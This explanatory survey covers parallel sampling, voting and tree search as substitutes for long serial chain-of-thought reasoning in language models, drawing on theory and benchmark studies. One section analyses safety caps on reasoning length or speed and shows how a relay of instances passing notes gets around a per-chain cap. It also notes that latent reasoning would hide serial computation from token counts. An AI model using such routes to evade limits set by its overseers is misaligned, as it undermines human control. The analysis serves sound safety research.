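# Parallel sampling and tree search as substitutes for long serial reasoning

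## Serial steps, parallel compute and the ways to trade one for the other

Parallel sampling and tree search spend extra computation on a problem by running many attempts, or many branches of one attempt, at the same time. The main alternative is to let a single attempt run longer. Developers use both approaches with large language models, and both raise the share of hard problems that a model solves. Each step of a long attempt can build on the step before, but short attempts that start together cannot build on one another unless something passes results between them. How well many short attempts can replace a long one depends on the problem and on how the attempts are combined. This has some practical importance because a few AI safety proposals would limit how long or how fast a system thinks without limiting the number of copies.

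### Why a chain of thought is serial

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words) through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the hardware processes every token of the prompt at once, so a long prompt adds very little serial computation. The layers run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. After the last layer, the network produces probabilities for the next token, a sampling step picks one, and the stack runs again on the lengthened text. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each of its tokens depends on the earlier ones, and the model can feed a result from the last layer back into the first only by writing a token.

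*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the serial computation behind one token. It treats the network as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, so that adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, and measures the longest path through the circuit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound runs from 4,490 operations in the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, because most of the growth is in width. Text length has little effect, since doubling it in the largest model adds 20 operations to a base of 11,322.

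A chain of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 of these passes, which allows more than a hundred million dependent operations. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can perform without a chain of thought, while T intermediate tokens let a transformer of fixed depth carry out any computation that a circuit of T logic gates performs. They also trained small transformers on synthetic tasks. One task was composing permutations, which means following a set of objects through a series of shuffles. Models with a chain of thought needed only a few layers to do this, while models without one needed a great many or failed altogether. Modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, did not show the same need for a chain of thought.

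Tokens are a convenient unit for serial depth because a given model has a roughly constant depth per token, but the unit could become less useful as models change. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth per token closely follows layer count across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are "within a factor of two of GPT-4". They worry about latent-reasoning designs, in which the network passes its internal state directly from one step to the next. Such a model could do a lot of serial computation that wouldn't show up in a count of written tokens.

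### Total work and serial depth

Two quantities describe any computation that runs on several processors. Total work, W, is all the computation summed over every processor. Serial depth, D, is the length of the longest run of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms*, which calls them work and span, derives a simple bound. In one time step p processors do at most p units of work, so the job takes at least W/p steps. The dependent steps have to follow one another whatever the hardware, so it also takes at least D steps. Hence

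time on p processors ≥ max(W/p, D).

The chapter's example is a small program that computes a Fibonacci number by splitting the task into subtasks. It has 17 pieces of equal length, 8 of which form the longest dependent run, so the best possible speedup on any machine is 17/8, a little over two. In general, if a program has W pieces and its longest dependent run has D, a scheduler that never leaves any of p processors idle while a piece is ready to run finishes within W/p + D steps, which is at most twice the optimum.

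Depth depends on the procedure used, and a problem may have a shallower procedure than the obvious one. Summing 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions in a row. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes the same 1,023 additions but only 10 levels, and the additions within each level can run in parallel. Likewise, a long chain of thought does not prove that the problem required one.

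Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, covers the common case of a job that is part serial and part perfectly parallel. If s is the serial fraction, the speedup on p processors is 1/(s + (1 − s)/p), which approaches 1/s as p grows. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, 5 of them serial. Twenty processors cut it to 9.75 hours, a speedup of about 10. A hundred cut it to 5.95 hours, and a thousand to 5.1. The 5 serial hours never shrink, so no number of processors can make the job more than 20 times faster.

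The law assumes a fixed algorithm, so switching algorithms can offer a way around it. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a set of University of Washington course notes, points out that with enough processors, an algorithm with less depth can be worth using even if it does more total work. Sampling and search are attempts to make that trade with language models. The extra work needed for a given cut in depth has to be measured, and it differs enormously between tasks.

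### Sampling, voting, search and exchange

Best-of-n sends the same prompt to n instances (running copies of the model, each with its own context), scores each finished answer and returns the highest-scoring one. The answers differ because the model samples each token randomly. The scorer, or verifier, may be a proof checker, a test suite or another model. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, called coverage or pass@n, is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, coverage is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300. Best-of-n succeeds this often only if the verifier picks a correct answer whenever there is one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an imperfect verifier has more chances to err as n grows, so accuracy can fall.

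Majority voting also draws n complete answers but needs no verifier. A program extracts the final answer from each chain, counts how often each one occurs and returns the most frequent. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality voting", because the winner may have less than half the votes. The method needs answers that a program can recognise as equal, such as numbers. It also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If 30% of samples contain the correct answer and 40% agree on a particular wrong one, drawing more samples only makes the wrong result more certain. With the same model, best-of-n with a perfect checker would reach 99% coverage after 13 samples.

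Beam search and tree search use scores to choose which partial solutions to extend. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by one step in several ways, scores all the extensions, retains the best few and repeats. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest current score. Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from board games, picks a branch by its average result so far plus a bonus for branches with few visits, extends it, estimates the value of the new position and updates the averages along the path. All three methods save work when the scores are good, but they can do worse than plain sampling when the scores are bad, because a search that has discarded every beginning of the correct solution cannot get it back. They are also less parallel than they look, since a finished solution still takes as many serial steps as it is long, and choosing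 what to extend next often has to wait for earlier scores.

Many systems fall between these methods. Prefix-Guided Sampling, from *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026), starts many chains, stops them all at a set length and ranks them by the model's internal confidence. It then completes only the top fraction and picks the answer by weighted vote. If 64 chains were stopped at 1,000 tokens and 16 of them continued to 10,000, the method would generate 208,000 tokens, compared with 640,000 for completing all 64. The serial depth would be about 10,000 tokens in both cases.

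Instances that exchange results usually work in rounds. Several instances work on the problem, or on separate parts of it, at the same time. Their results then go into the prompts of the next round's instances, which can correct, combine or continue them. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) describes models that learn when to split a task and when to join the pieces. In one such system, ThreadWeaver, ordinary software pastes the text of all branches together and the model reads the result before continuing. Other designs don't use separate rounds. In GroupThink, parallel threads can read each other's unfinished text token by token. Independent samples together have about as much serial depth as their longest chain, but with exchange the longest chains of successive rounds add up, so the system as a whole can reason for longer than any of its members.

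### Which problems split up

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources they need grow with the input size n. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, and polylogarithmic growth is no faster than some fixed power of log n, which is far slower. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400.

The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. NC contains those that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic depth, and is the usual formalisation of "parallelises well". TC0 is a much smaller class, containing the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input. These circuits may use majority gates, which output whichever bit most of their inputs carry. L contains the problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional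 to the logarithm of the input length, enough to hold a few counters or positions in the input. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The standard example is computing the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P.

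TC0 lies inside L, L inside NC and NC inside P. Complexity theorists widely believe that each class is strictly smaller than the next, and claims that a problem can't be parallelized efficiently generally rest on that belief. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. That theorem concerns how many gates certain circuits need and does not separate NC from P.

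*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses these classes to describe what transformers can compute with chains of different lengths. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC0, and one whose chain grows as log n can solve only problems in L. A chain proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input once and moves between a fixed number of internal states. With polynomially long chains, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. In theory, then, a few extra tokens add little, and the gain comes from chains that lengthen with the problem. These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that polynomially many passes through a large model would be practical.

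Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the parallel class TC, which is the same class as NC. They argue that many important problems are inherently serial. They also caution that the definition concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may need few serial steps even when the exact one needs many.

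With enough hardware, even an inherently serial problem can be solved in few serial steps. One can write out a table with the correct answer to every possible input and look up the right row, which takes very little depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this trick because an input of n bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ rows; for 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system could also guess all the intermediate results of a long calculation and check the links between them in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For this reason, the definition of an inherently serial problem allows only polynomially many processors. Sheffield and colleagues instead limit circuits to 10²⁶ gates in their depth measure.

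Whether parallel compute can replace serial reasoning depends on the kind of parallel compute. Unlimited hardware may be able to replace it where workers that exchange results over a few rounds cannot. Those workers may still solve problems that no realistic number of independent samples would solve.

### Three kinds of cap

A per-chain cap limits the length of any single chain of thought. An end-to-end cap limits serial depth across all instances together, including whatever passes between them as messages or stored notes. A speed cap limits how many tokens or steps an instance may produce per second. Suppose that a calculation takes 60,000 tokens of reasoning, each step of which uses the one before, and that an instance writes 50 tokens per second. Here are three ways of running the model:

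| Run | Longest chain (tokens) | Serial depth (tokens) | Total work (tokens) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20 min |
| Relay of six instances, each continuing from the last one's notes | 10,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20 min |
| 1,000 independent chains | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 3 min 20 s |

A per-chain cap of 10,000 tokens rules out the single chain but allows the relay, although the relay does the same reasoning in the same order. The cap only requires the relay to fit the state of the calculation into a note every 10,000 tokens. An end-to-end cap of 10,000 tokens stops the relay after its first instance but allows the thousand independent chains, which together do more than 160 times the work of the full relay and may never finish the calculation.

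Enforcing an end-to-end cap requires tracing which text fed into which. The right measure is the critical path, the longest sequence of tokens that depend on one another, which Xie and Lian use to predict waiting time. Suppose five threads run in parallel, a summary follows, and five more threads start from the summary. The critical path is the longest thread in the first group, plus the summary, plus the longest thread in the second. If these are 4,000, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens long, the depth is 8,000, even if the ten threads and the summary total 30,000. Restarting the count whenever an instance reads a stored note would turn the end-to-end cap back into a per-chain cap.

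A speed cap of 50 tokens per second does not rule out any calculation, so it allows all three runs, but it determines how long they take. On hardware that could otherwise write 500 tokens per second, the cap lengthens the relay from 2 minutes to 20, and running extra copies does not shorten it. Combined with a deadline, the speed cap acts as an end-to-end cap, because an hour at 50 tokens per second allows a depth of at most 180,000 tokens, however many instances take part.

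The question for each of these caps is what a system still cannot do under it, even with unlimited parallel compute. Theory answers this only for problems that split up completely and for those that, if the usual conjectures hold, barely split at all. Nobody has proved where tasks like proving a theorem, writing a program or planning a journey fall between these extremes, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

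## Voting and best-of-n on competition mathematics and programming

Researchers often test parallel sampling on competition problems because software can grade the answers. Each question in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has an integer answer from 0 to 999, and a programming contest submission either passes its tests or fails. Researchers can draw hundreds of attempts at a problem, count the correct ones, and check whether a system without the answer key would have picked one of them.

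### The arithmetic of coverage and voting

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, coverage (the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds) is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Coverage approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero, but reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, which is roughly 30 when p is 10% and 30,000 when p is 0.01%.

Majority voting depends instead on how much more often samples give the right answer than the most common wrong one. In the earlier example, where 30% of samples are right and 40% agree on one wrong answer, coverage approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but voting gets worse. If the remaining answers are too scattered to win the vote, a vote of 100 attempts is right about 11% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time. If the most common wrong answer's share drops to 20% while the accuracy of a single attempt stays at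 30%, a vote of 100 is right about 92% of the time and a vote of 400 more than 99%.

A benchmark score averages over problems, which can hide these differences. A model that solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half never has a single-attempt accuracy of 30%, but its coverage can't exceed 50%. To estimate coverage, researchers usually draw a larger pool of N attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of n contains at least one of them:

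coverage at n ≈ 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 64 attempts are correct, the estimate for n = 8 is 24%.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced voting over chains of thought in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They reasoned that different valid routes lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues used much larger samples in *Large Language Monkeys* to measure coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Coverage often rose by a roughly constant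 amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold. Both studies predate models trained to reason at length, and the more recent question is whether sampling still helps when a single attempt already contains a long chain of thought.

### Fresh attempts against repeated revision

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared fresh attempts with repeated revision on the 30 AIME questions from 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, all of which think before answering. The experimenters set no thinking budget, though the open models had a maximum context of 32,000 tokens.

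In the parallel condition, a model answered the same question several times from scratch. The experimenters chose the final answer by majority vote in mathematics. In programming, they took the program that passed the most tests, some supplied with the problem and some written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the sequential condition, the model produced up to eight answers in a row, and the last one counted. Before each new answer, it saw either its latest answer or all its earlier ones, with a prompt such as "Please re-answer" or a request to find and fix mistakes. In some programming runs, it also saw the error messages from the supplied tests.

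Parallel sampling scored higher on both benchmarks when the number of solutions was held equal. In programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained most from it on the hardest problems. Asking a model to look for its mistakes didn't help more than asking it to answer again, and the Qwen3 models' accuracy on AIME sometimes fell over successive revisions.

This is puzzling, since a model that sees its earlier answers could ignore them and start over. Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons: that parallel sampling benefits from the vote, that revision suffers from longer prompts, and that a model explores less once it has seen an answer. To test the effect of voting, they applied the same selection methods to the revised answers, but this did not raise accuracy on AIME. Parallel sampling still did better there even when they assumed a perfect verifier for both conditions. In programming, selection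 recovered some correct programs that later revisions had broken, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Prompt length made little difference either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems per attempt with a normal prompt and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before it. Revision also lost when the prompt included only the latest solution, and a solution normally adds one or two thousand tokens.

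The evidence for reduced exploration is stronger. Models produced much shorter reasoning when given earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 tokens in some runs. Their answers also became more alike: on a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 in the parallel condition and 0.96 under revision. In one AIME chain, Qwen3-14B gave almost the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth solutions, answering 147 both times instead of 735. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns that copy from earlier text, whether or not the earlier answers were right.

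They then also gave the revising models error messages from the hidden tests, so the models got feedback on every wrong program. With this feedback, revision matched parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. Such feedback is rarely available outside an experiment, but the result suggests that revision is weak mainly when the model has no new information to work with.

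The revising models produced less reasoning per solution, so the parallel condition used more tokens for the same number of solutions. Some of its lead may come from the extra reasoning.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency to get stuck over longer runs. The researchers tested 27 combinations of revision method, model and benchmark, with 60 answers per run, and grouped answers with similar reasoning. They call a set of answers an attractor if runs tend to enter it and then have less than a 10% chance of leaving at the next step. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four steps. Getting stuck is harmless if the answer is right. By comparing pairs of runs on the same question, they estimated that at least 7.7% of the attractors held only wrong answers even though the model could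 reach a right one, and that escaping these attractors would add nearly 6 points of accuracy.

Their remedy was to pick one of three models at random for each call, either GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, or one of two weaker models. Another model may not get stuck on the same answer. With this change, revision had 3.3 percentage points more coverage, the share of problems for which a correct answer appears at any stage, than the same number of independent attempts. But the mixture also abandoned correct answers more often, so simple mixing lowered final accuracy. Final accuracy rose, by about 2 points, only with a schedule that balanced mixing against using the strongest model alone. They report this gain for a method that merges several drafts in each round, and they did not test frontier models.

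### When continued reasoning wins

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They compared three, six or nine independent chains with the same number of sequential steps, using the same total token budget. The sequential runs scored higher in 43 of the 45 configurations, tied in one and lost in one. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel chains.

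The token budget probably explains much of this. Each parallel chain and each sequential step was limited to 4,096 tokens, but a sequential step could use all the earlier reasoning, and the model was prompted to continue its analysis and check for gaps. A six-step run could build a single line of reasoning up to 24,576 tokens long. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of work, a chain that stops at 4,096 is unlikely to finish it, and a vote among unfinished chains won't help much. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3-235B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 with three parallel chains and 40.0% with nine. The gap between the two methods was usually smaller on the science questions, which may need less working out.

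The exact count of wins is somewhat uncertain. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The reported scores also differ between tables. GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six sequential steps in the main results, but at most 56.7% in a comparison of seven ways to weight the steps. The lower score would only tie with parallel voting. Discrepancies of this size would not close the large gaps for the Qwen3 models.

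Sharma and Chopra's experiment in effect tests a per-chain cap of 4,096 tokens with and without a relay, though they did not set out to study caps. The relay recovered much accuracy that independent chains could not.

### Many short answers against one long chain

A more direct way to replace serial reasoning is to skip the long chain and sample short solutions. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such a model normally writes a long passage of trying approaches and backtracking, followed by a clean solution. Ma and colleagues filled in the exploratory passage for the model with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. They call the method NoThinking, although the model still writes out the steps of its solution.

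NoThinking used 2 to 5 times fewer tokens per attempt. On most benchmarks it was less accurate than full thinking in a single attempt, but its coverage caught up at the largest sample sizes, which ranged from 16 to 64. On two sets of theorem-proving tasks it matched full thinking from the first attempt. The compiler for Lean, a formal proof language, can check every proof in these tasks, so coverage turns directly into accuracy. Parallel short attempts equalled the accuracy of a single full chain with a quarter of the total tokens and a seventh of the latency, measured as the length of the longest parallel attempt.

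Without a checker, the results were more mixed. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a confidence-weighted vote over short attempts scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for one full chain, and had a ninth of the latency. On LiveCodeBench, the full chain did better. Voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct ones may share hardly any text, so Ma and colleagues had to take the answer in which the model was most confident, and confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

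They also compared the two modes at equal token budgets, but some of those results exaggerate the difference. At 700 tokens per attempt on the AMC, an easier mathematics contest, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9%. The experimenters enforced the budget by cutting off the chain and demanding an answer, so a model trained to explore first had to answer before it had finished. At about 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead on single attempts, but NoThinking overtook it with two or more. *AdaptThink* (2025), a follow-up that trains models to choose between the modes, reports that long thinking helps notably only on challenging problems.

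Difficulty matters because short attempts can replace a long chain only if they sometimes succeed. If a long chain solves a problem half the time and a short attempt succeeds 1% of the time, matching the long chain takes 69 short attempts and a reliable checker. If a short attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries, it takes about 69,000. For some graph tasks, covered in later sections, the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

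The four studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things:

| Study | Serial method | Parallel method | Held equal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Repeated revision of finished answers | Fresh attempts with full thinking | Number of solutions | Parallel better |
| Rance and colleagues | Up to 60 revised answers | 60 fresh attempts | Number of attempts | No consistent winner with one model; serial usually better with mixed models |
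| Sharma and Chopra | 3 to 9 steps that continue earlier reasoning | 3 to 9 chains of at most 4,096 tokens | Total tokens | Serial nearly always better |
| Ma and colleagues | One long trained chain | Many short solutions | Neither tokens nor time, in the uncapped comparison | Similar accuracy on several tasks, with less waiting |

"Sequential" can mean letting a chain run to its natural length or asking a model to reconsider a finished answer. Gu and colleagues distinguish these as scaling thoughts and scaling solutions. The results are consistent if a model gains a lot from the serial reasoning it would naturally do on a hard problem, but little from going over a finished answer without new information. Fresh attempts are then a good use of additional compute once each chain has had room to finish, but a much worse use when a tight limit stops every chain halfway.

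### From coverage to a chosen answer

Coverage is only a ceiling for a system that has to return one answer. In the NoThinking experiments the distance to that ceiling was large. The scores below come from short solutions with limits of 3,500 tokens on AIME and 2,400 on AMC:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
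| AIME 2025 | 53.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 95.0% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |

On AIME 2024, the best selection method scored 27 points lower than a perfect checker would have. More samples don't necessarily close such a gap. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) proposes the simpler rule of returning the shortest sampled solution, which needs no reward model and also works for outputs that can't be put to a vote.

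Programming sits between these cases, because tests can check a program but often miss errors. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worked out the consequences in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, published in 2024. Suppose that a system draws programs until one passes the tests. A correct program always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. If p is the chance that a single program is correct, the chance that the accepted program is correct is

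p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that some program passes, but they do not make the accepted program more likely to be correct. With f = 5%, the ceiling is 95% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 69% when p is 10%, and 17% when p is 1%. The checker is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where many samples would be most useful. To get the ceiling above 90% at p = 1%, f has to fall to about 0.1%.

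Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced more of these false positives on two common programming benchmarks. They concluded that no amount of resampling could raise a weak model to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. If a wrong program is worse than no program, the best number of samples can be below 10, because each extra sample on a hard problem is another chance for a wrong program to be accepted.

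Gu and colleagues' data show the same dependence on the checker. Parallel sampling's lead over revision was wider when programs were selected with the full set of hidden tests than with the supplied and generated tests. Fresh attempts produce more varied programs, and a better checker can more reliably pick out the correct ones.

### Whether base models catch up with trained ones

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what long reasoning adds to a model's coverage. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program grades the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. The base model is the model before this training. If the base model could solve everything the trained model solves, given enough samples, then training would have improved only efficiency, and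 sampling with a good checker could replace it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is roughly the case. The models they tested that were trained with reinforcement learning did much better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Programming tasks showed the same pattern. Distillation was an exception, as a model that learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its own base model at every sample size.

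In this result, sampling many times substituted for training more than for serial depth. Yue and colleagues allowed both models up to 16,384 tokens in the mathematics tests, and the base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME questions tended to be long and to include backtracking. The result therefore does not show that short chains can replace long ones.

Critics objected that drawing many samples rewards guessing. Random guessing would find the right answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set fraction of attempts are correct, and reports that this measure changes the ranking of popular training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires both the chain of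 thought and the answer to be correct. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples.

In that study, an 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The advantage was much less clear on easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had also read a small number of chains themselves, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. On AIME, guessing probably inflates the base models' scores but doesn't account for the whole effect.

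Training can also make some problems solvable while making others unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the drop in the total hid the gains.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned how many of the crossings were real. Estimates at neighbouring sample sizes reuse the same attempts, so one curve can stay below another over a long stretch by chance. Yang tested nine public trained models against their base models at the usual token limits. Only one pair met the standard for a real crossing, and only narrowly. It no longer did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

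Short token limits also distorted the comparison by holding back the base model. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the two models' curves did not cross. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but within the margin of error. At 32,000 tokens, the crossing was statistically supported.

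On 1,060 fresh problems with a 32,000-token limit, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, starting somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. The losses were small. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter models was 7.6 points ahead of the base model on single attempts and 2.0 points behind it at 128 samples. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss. In separate training runs from another small base model, all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096.

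This loss in coverage matters little for a system that chooses by voting, because a correct answer that appears once in 128 attempts would lose the vote anyway. A system with a reliable checker could use that answer, so it would have some reason to keep sampling from the base model.

Yang traced the loss to a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME questions in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one question 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training helped with hard problems, but for 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Adding votes only reinforces that answer, and drawing more samples rarely produces a different one. The trained model failed on most of these problems even when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

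## Finding a path through a graph with many short chains or one long one

Graph problems let an experimenter set the number of reasoning steps, which is hard to determine for competition problems. This makes it easier to test how much of a long chain short ones could replace. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The obvious way to check whether two nodes are connected is to start at one and follow edges, and the experimenter can make the route as long as they like. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, used such problems to argue that matching one long chain of thought can take exponentially many short ones.

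### The task

The model receives a list of edges, a start node s and two target nodes, t₁ and t₂. A path leads from s to exactly one of the targets, and the model has to say which. The graph has two disconnected components of identical shape, one containing s and the correct target, the other containing the wrong target. The node numbers and edge order are random, so they don't reveal the answer, and guessing scores 50%.

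The textbook version of the problem is to decide whether s connects to a single node t. A path proves that the answer is yes, but there is no equally simple proof that the answer is no. With two targets, there is always a path that proves the right answer, and a short program can check it. This makes it possible to test both majority voting and best-of-n with a reliable verifier.

Mirtaheri and colleagues use two families of graphs. One is the two-path graph, which consists of two separate lines of L nodes each. The node s is at one end of a line, the first target is at the opposite end of that line, and the second target is at an end of the other line. Neither line branches, so the only difficulty is the distance between s and the first target.

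A bridge graph adds wrong turns. It has two pieces, each a row of d stages, where d is the depth. Each stage connects one junction to the next by a short path and a long path, and in some versions a dead end also branches off the junction. The start is at the first junction of one piece, and there is a target at the last junction of each piece.

### Three theorems

The most general theorem compares chains of very different lengths. It assumes that the constant-depth circuit class TC0 does not contain the logarithmic-memory class L. For graphs with n nodes and transformers with a fixed number of layers, it has two parts:

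- For some constant c, a transformer that writes one chain of at most nᶜ tokens can solve every instance.
- For any constants C₁ and C₂, a majority vote over at most n^C₁ independent chains, each of at most C₂ tokens, has accuracy at most 1/2 + o(1), where o(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The second part is about the worst case. It guarantees that hard graphs exist for infinitely many sizes, but typical graphs might be easier.

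The proof turns the voting system into one shallow circuit. A TC0 circuit can closely approximate one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Stacking a constant number of passes keeps the depth constant, running many chains side by side only makes the circuit wider, and the vote is a single majority gate. If the system reliably beat a coin flip, a TC0 circuit could solve connectivity on any undirected graph, meaning one whose edges run both ways. Every problem in L can be translated into that problem, so L would lie inside TC0, contrary to what Mirtaheri and colleagues describe as a common conjecture.

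The theorem covers only chains whose length does not grow with the graph, and it shows that the number of chains must grow faster than any polynomial, which is weaker than showing exponential growth. The other two theorems go further by using a simpler model of computation in place of the transformer. In this query model, an algorithm learns about the graph only by naming a node and receiving a list of its neighbours. The number of queries represents the length of the chain.

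Mirtaheri and colleagues call this a "simplifying abstraction". They reason that a transformer with few layers can look only a few edges ahead, so each node it writes should be either close to one it has already written or picked at random. They have not proved that transformers are limited in this way, so the next two results are theorems about the query model and apply to language models only to the extent that the abstraction holds.

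For two paths of L nodes, L at least 3, the theorem states that

- L − 1 queries are enough to answer correctly every time;
- any algorithm that makes at most (L − 2)/2 queries is correct with probability exactly 1/2.

With L = 20, nineteen queries are enough to find the answer, but nine do no better than guessing. When the two paths are lined up side by side, there are 19 gaps between neighbouring positions, and a query at one position reveals what happens in at most two of them. Nine queries therefore leave at least one gap that the algorithm has not seen on either path. The paths are equally likely to run straight across that gap or swap over, and the answer depends on which they do. Voting over many such chains doesn't help because, on average, they favour the right answer no more than the wrong one.

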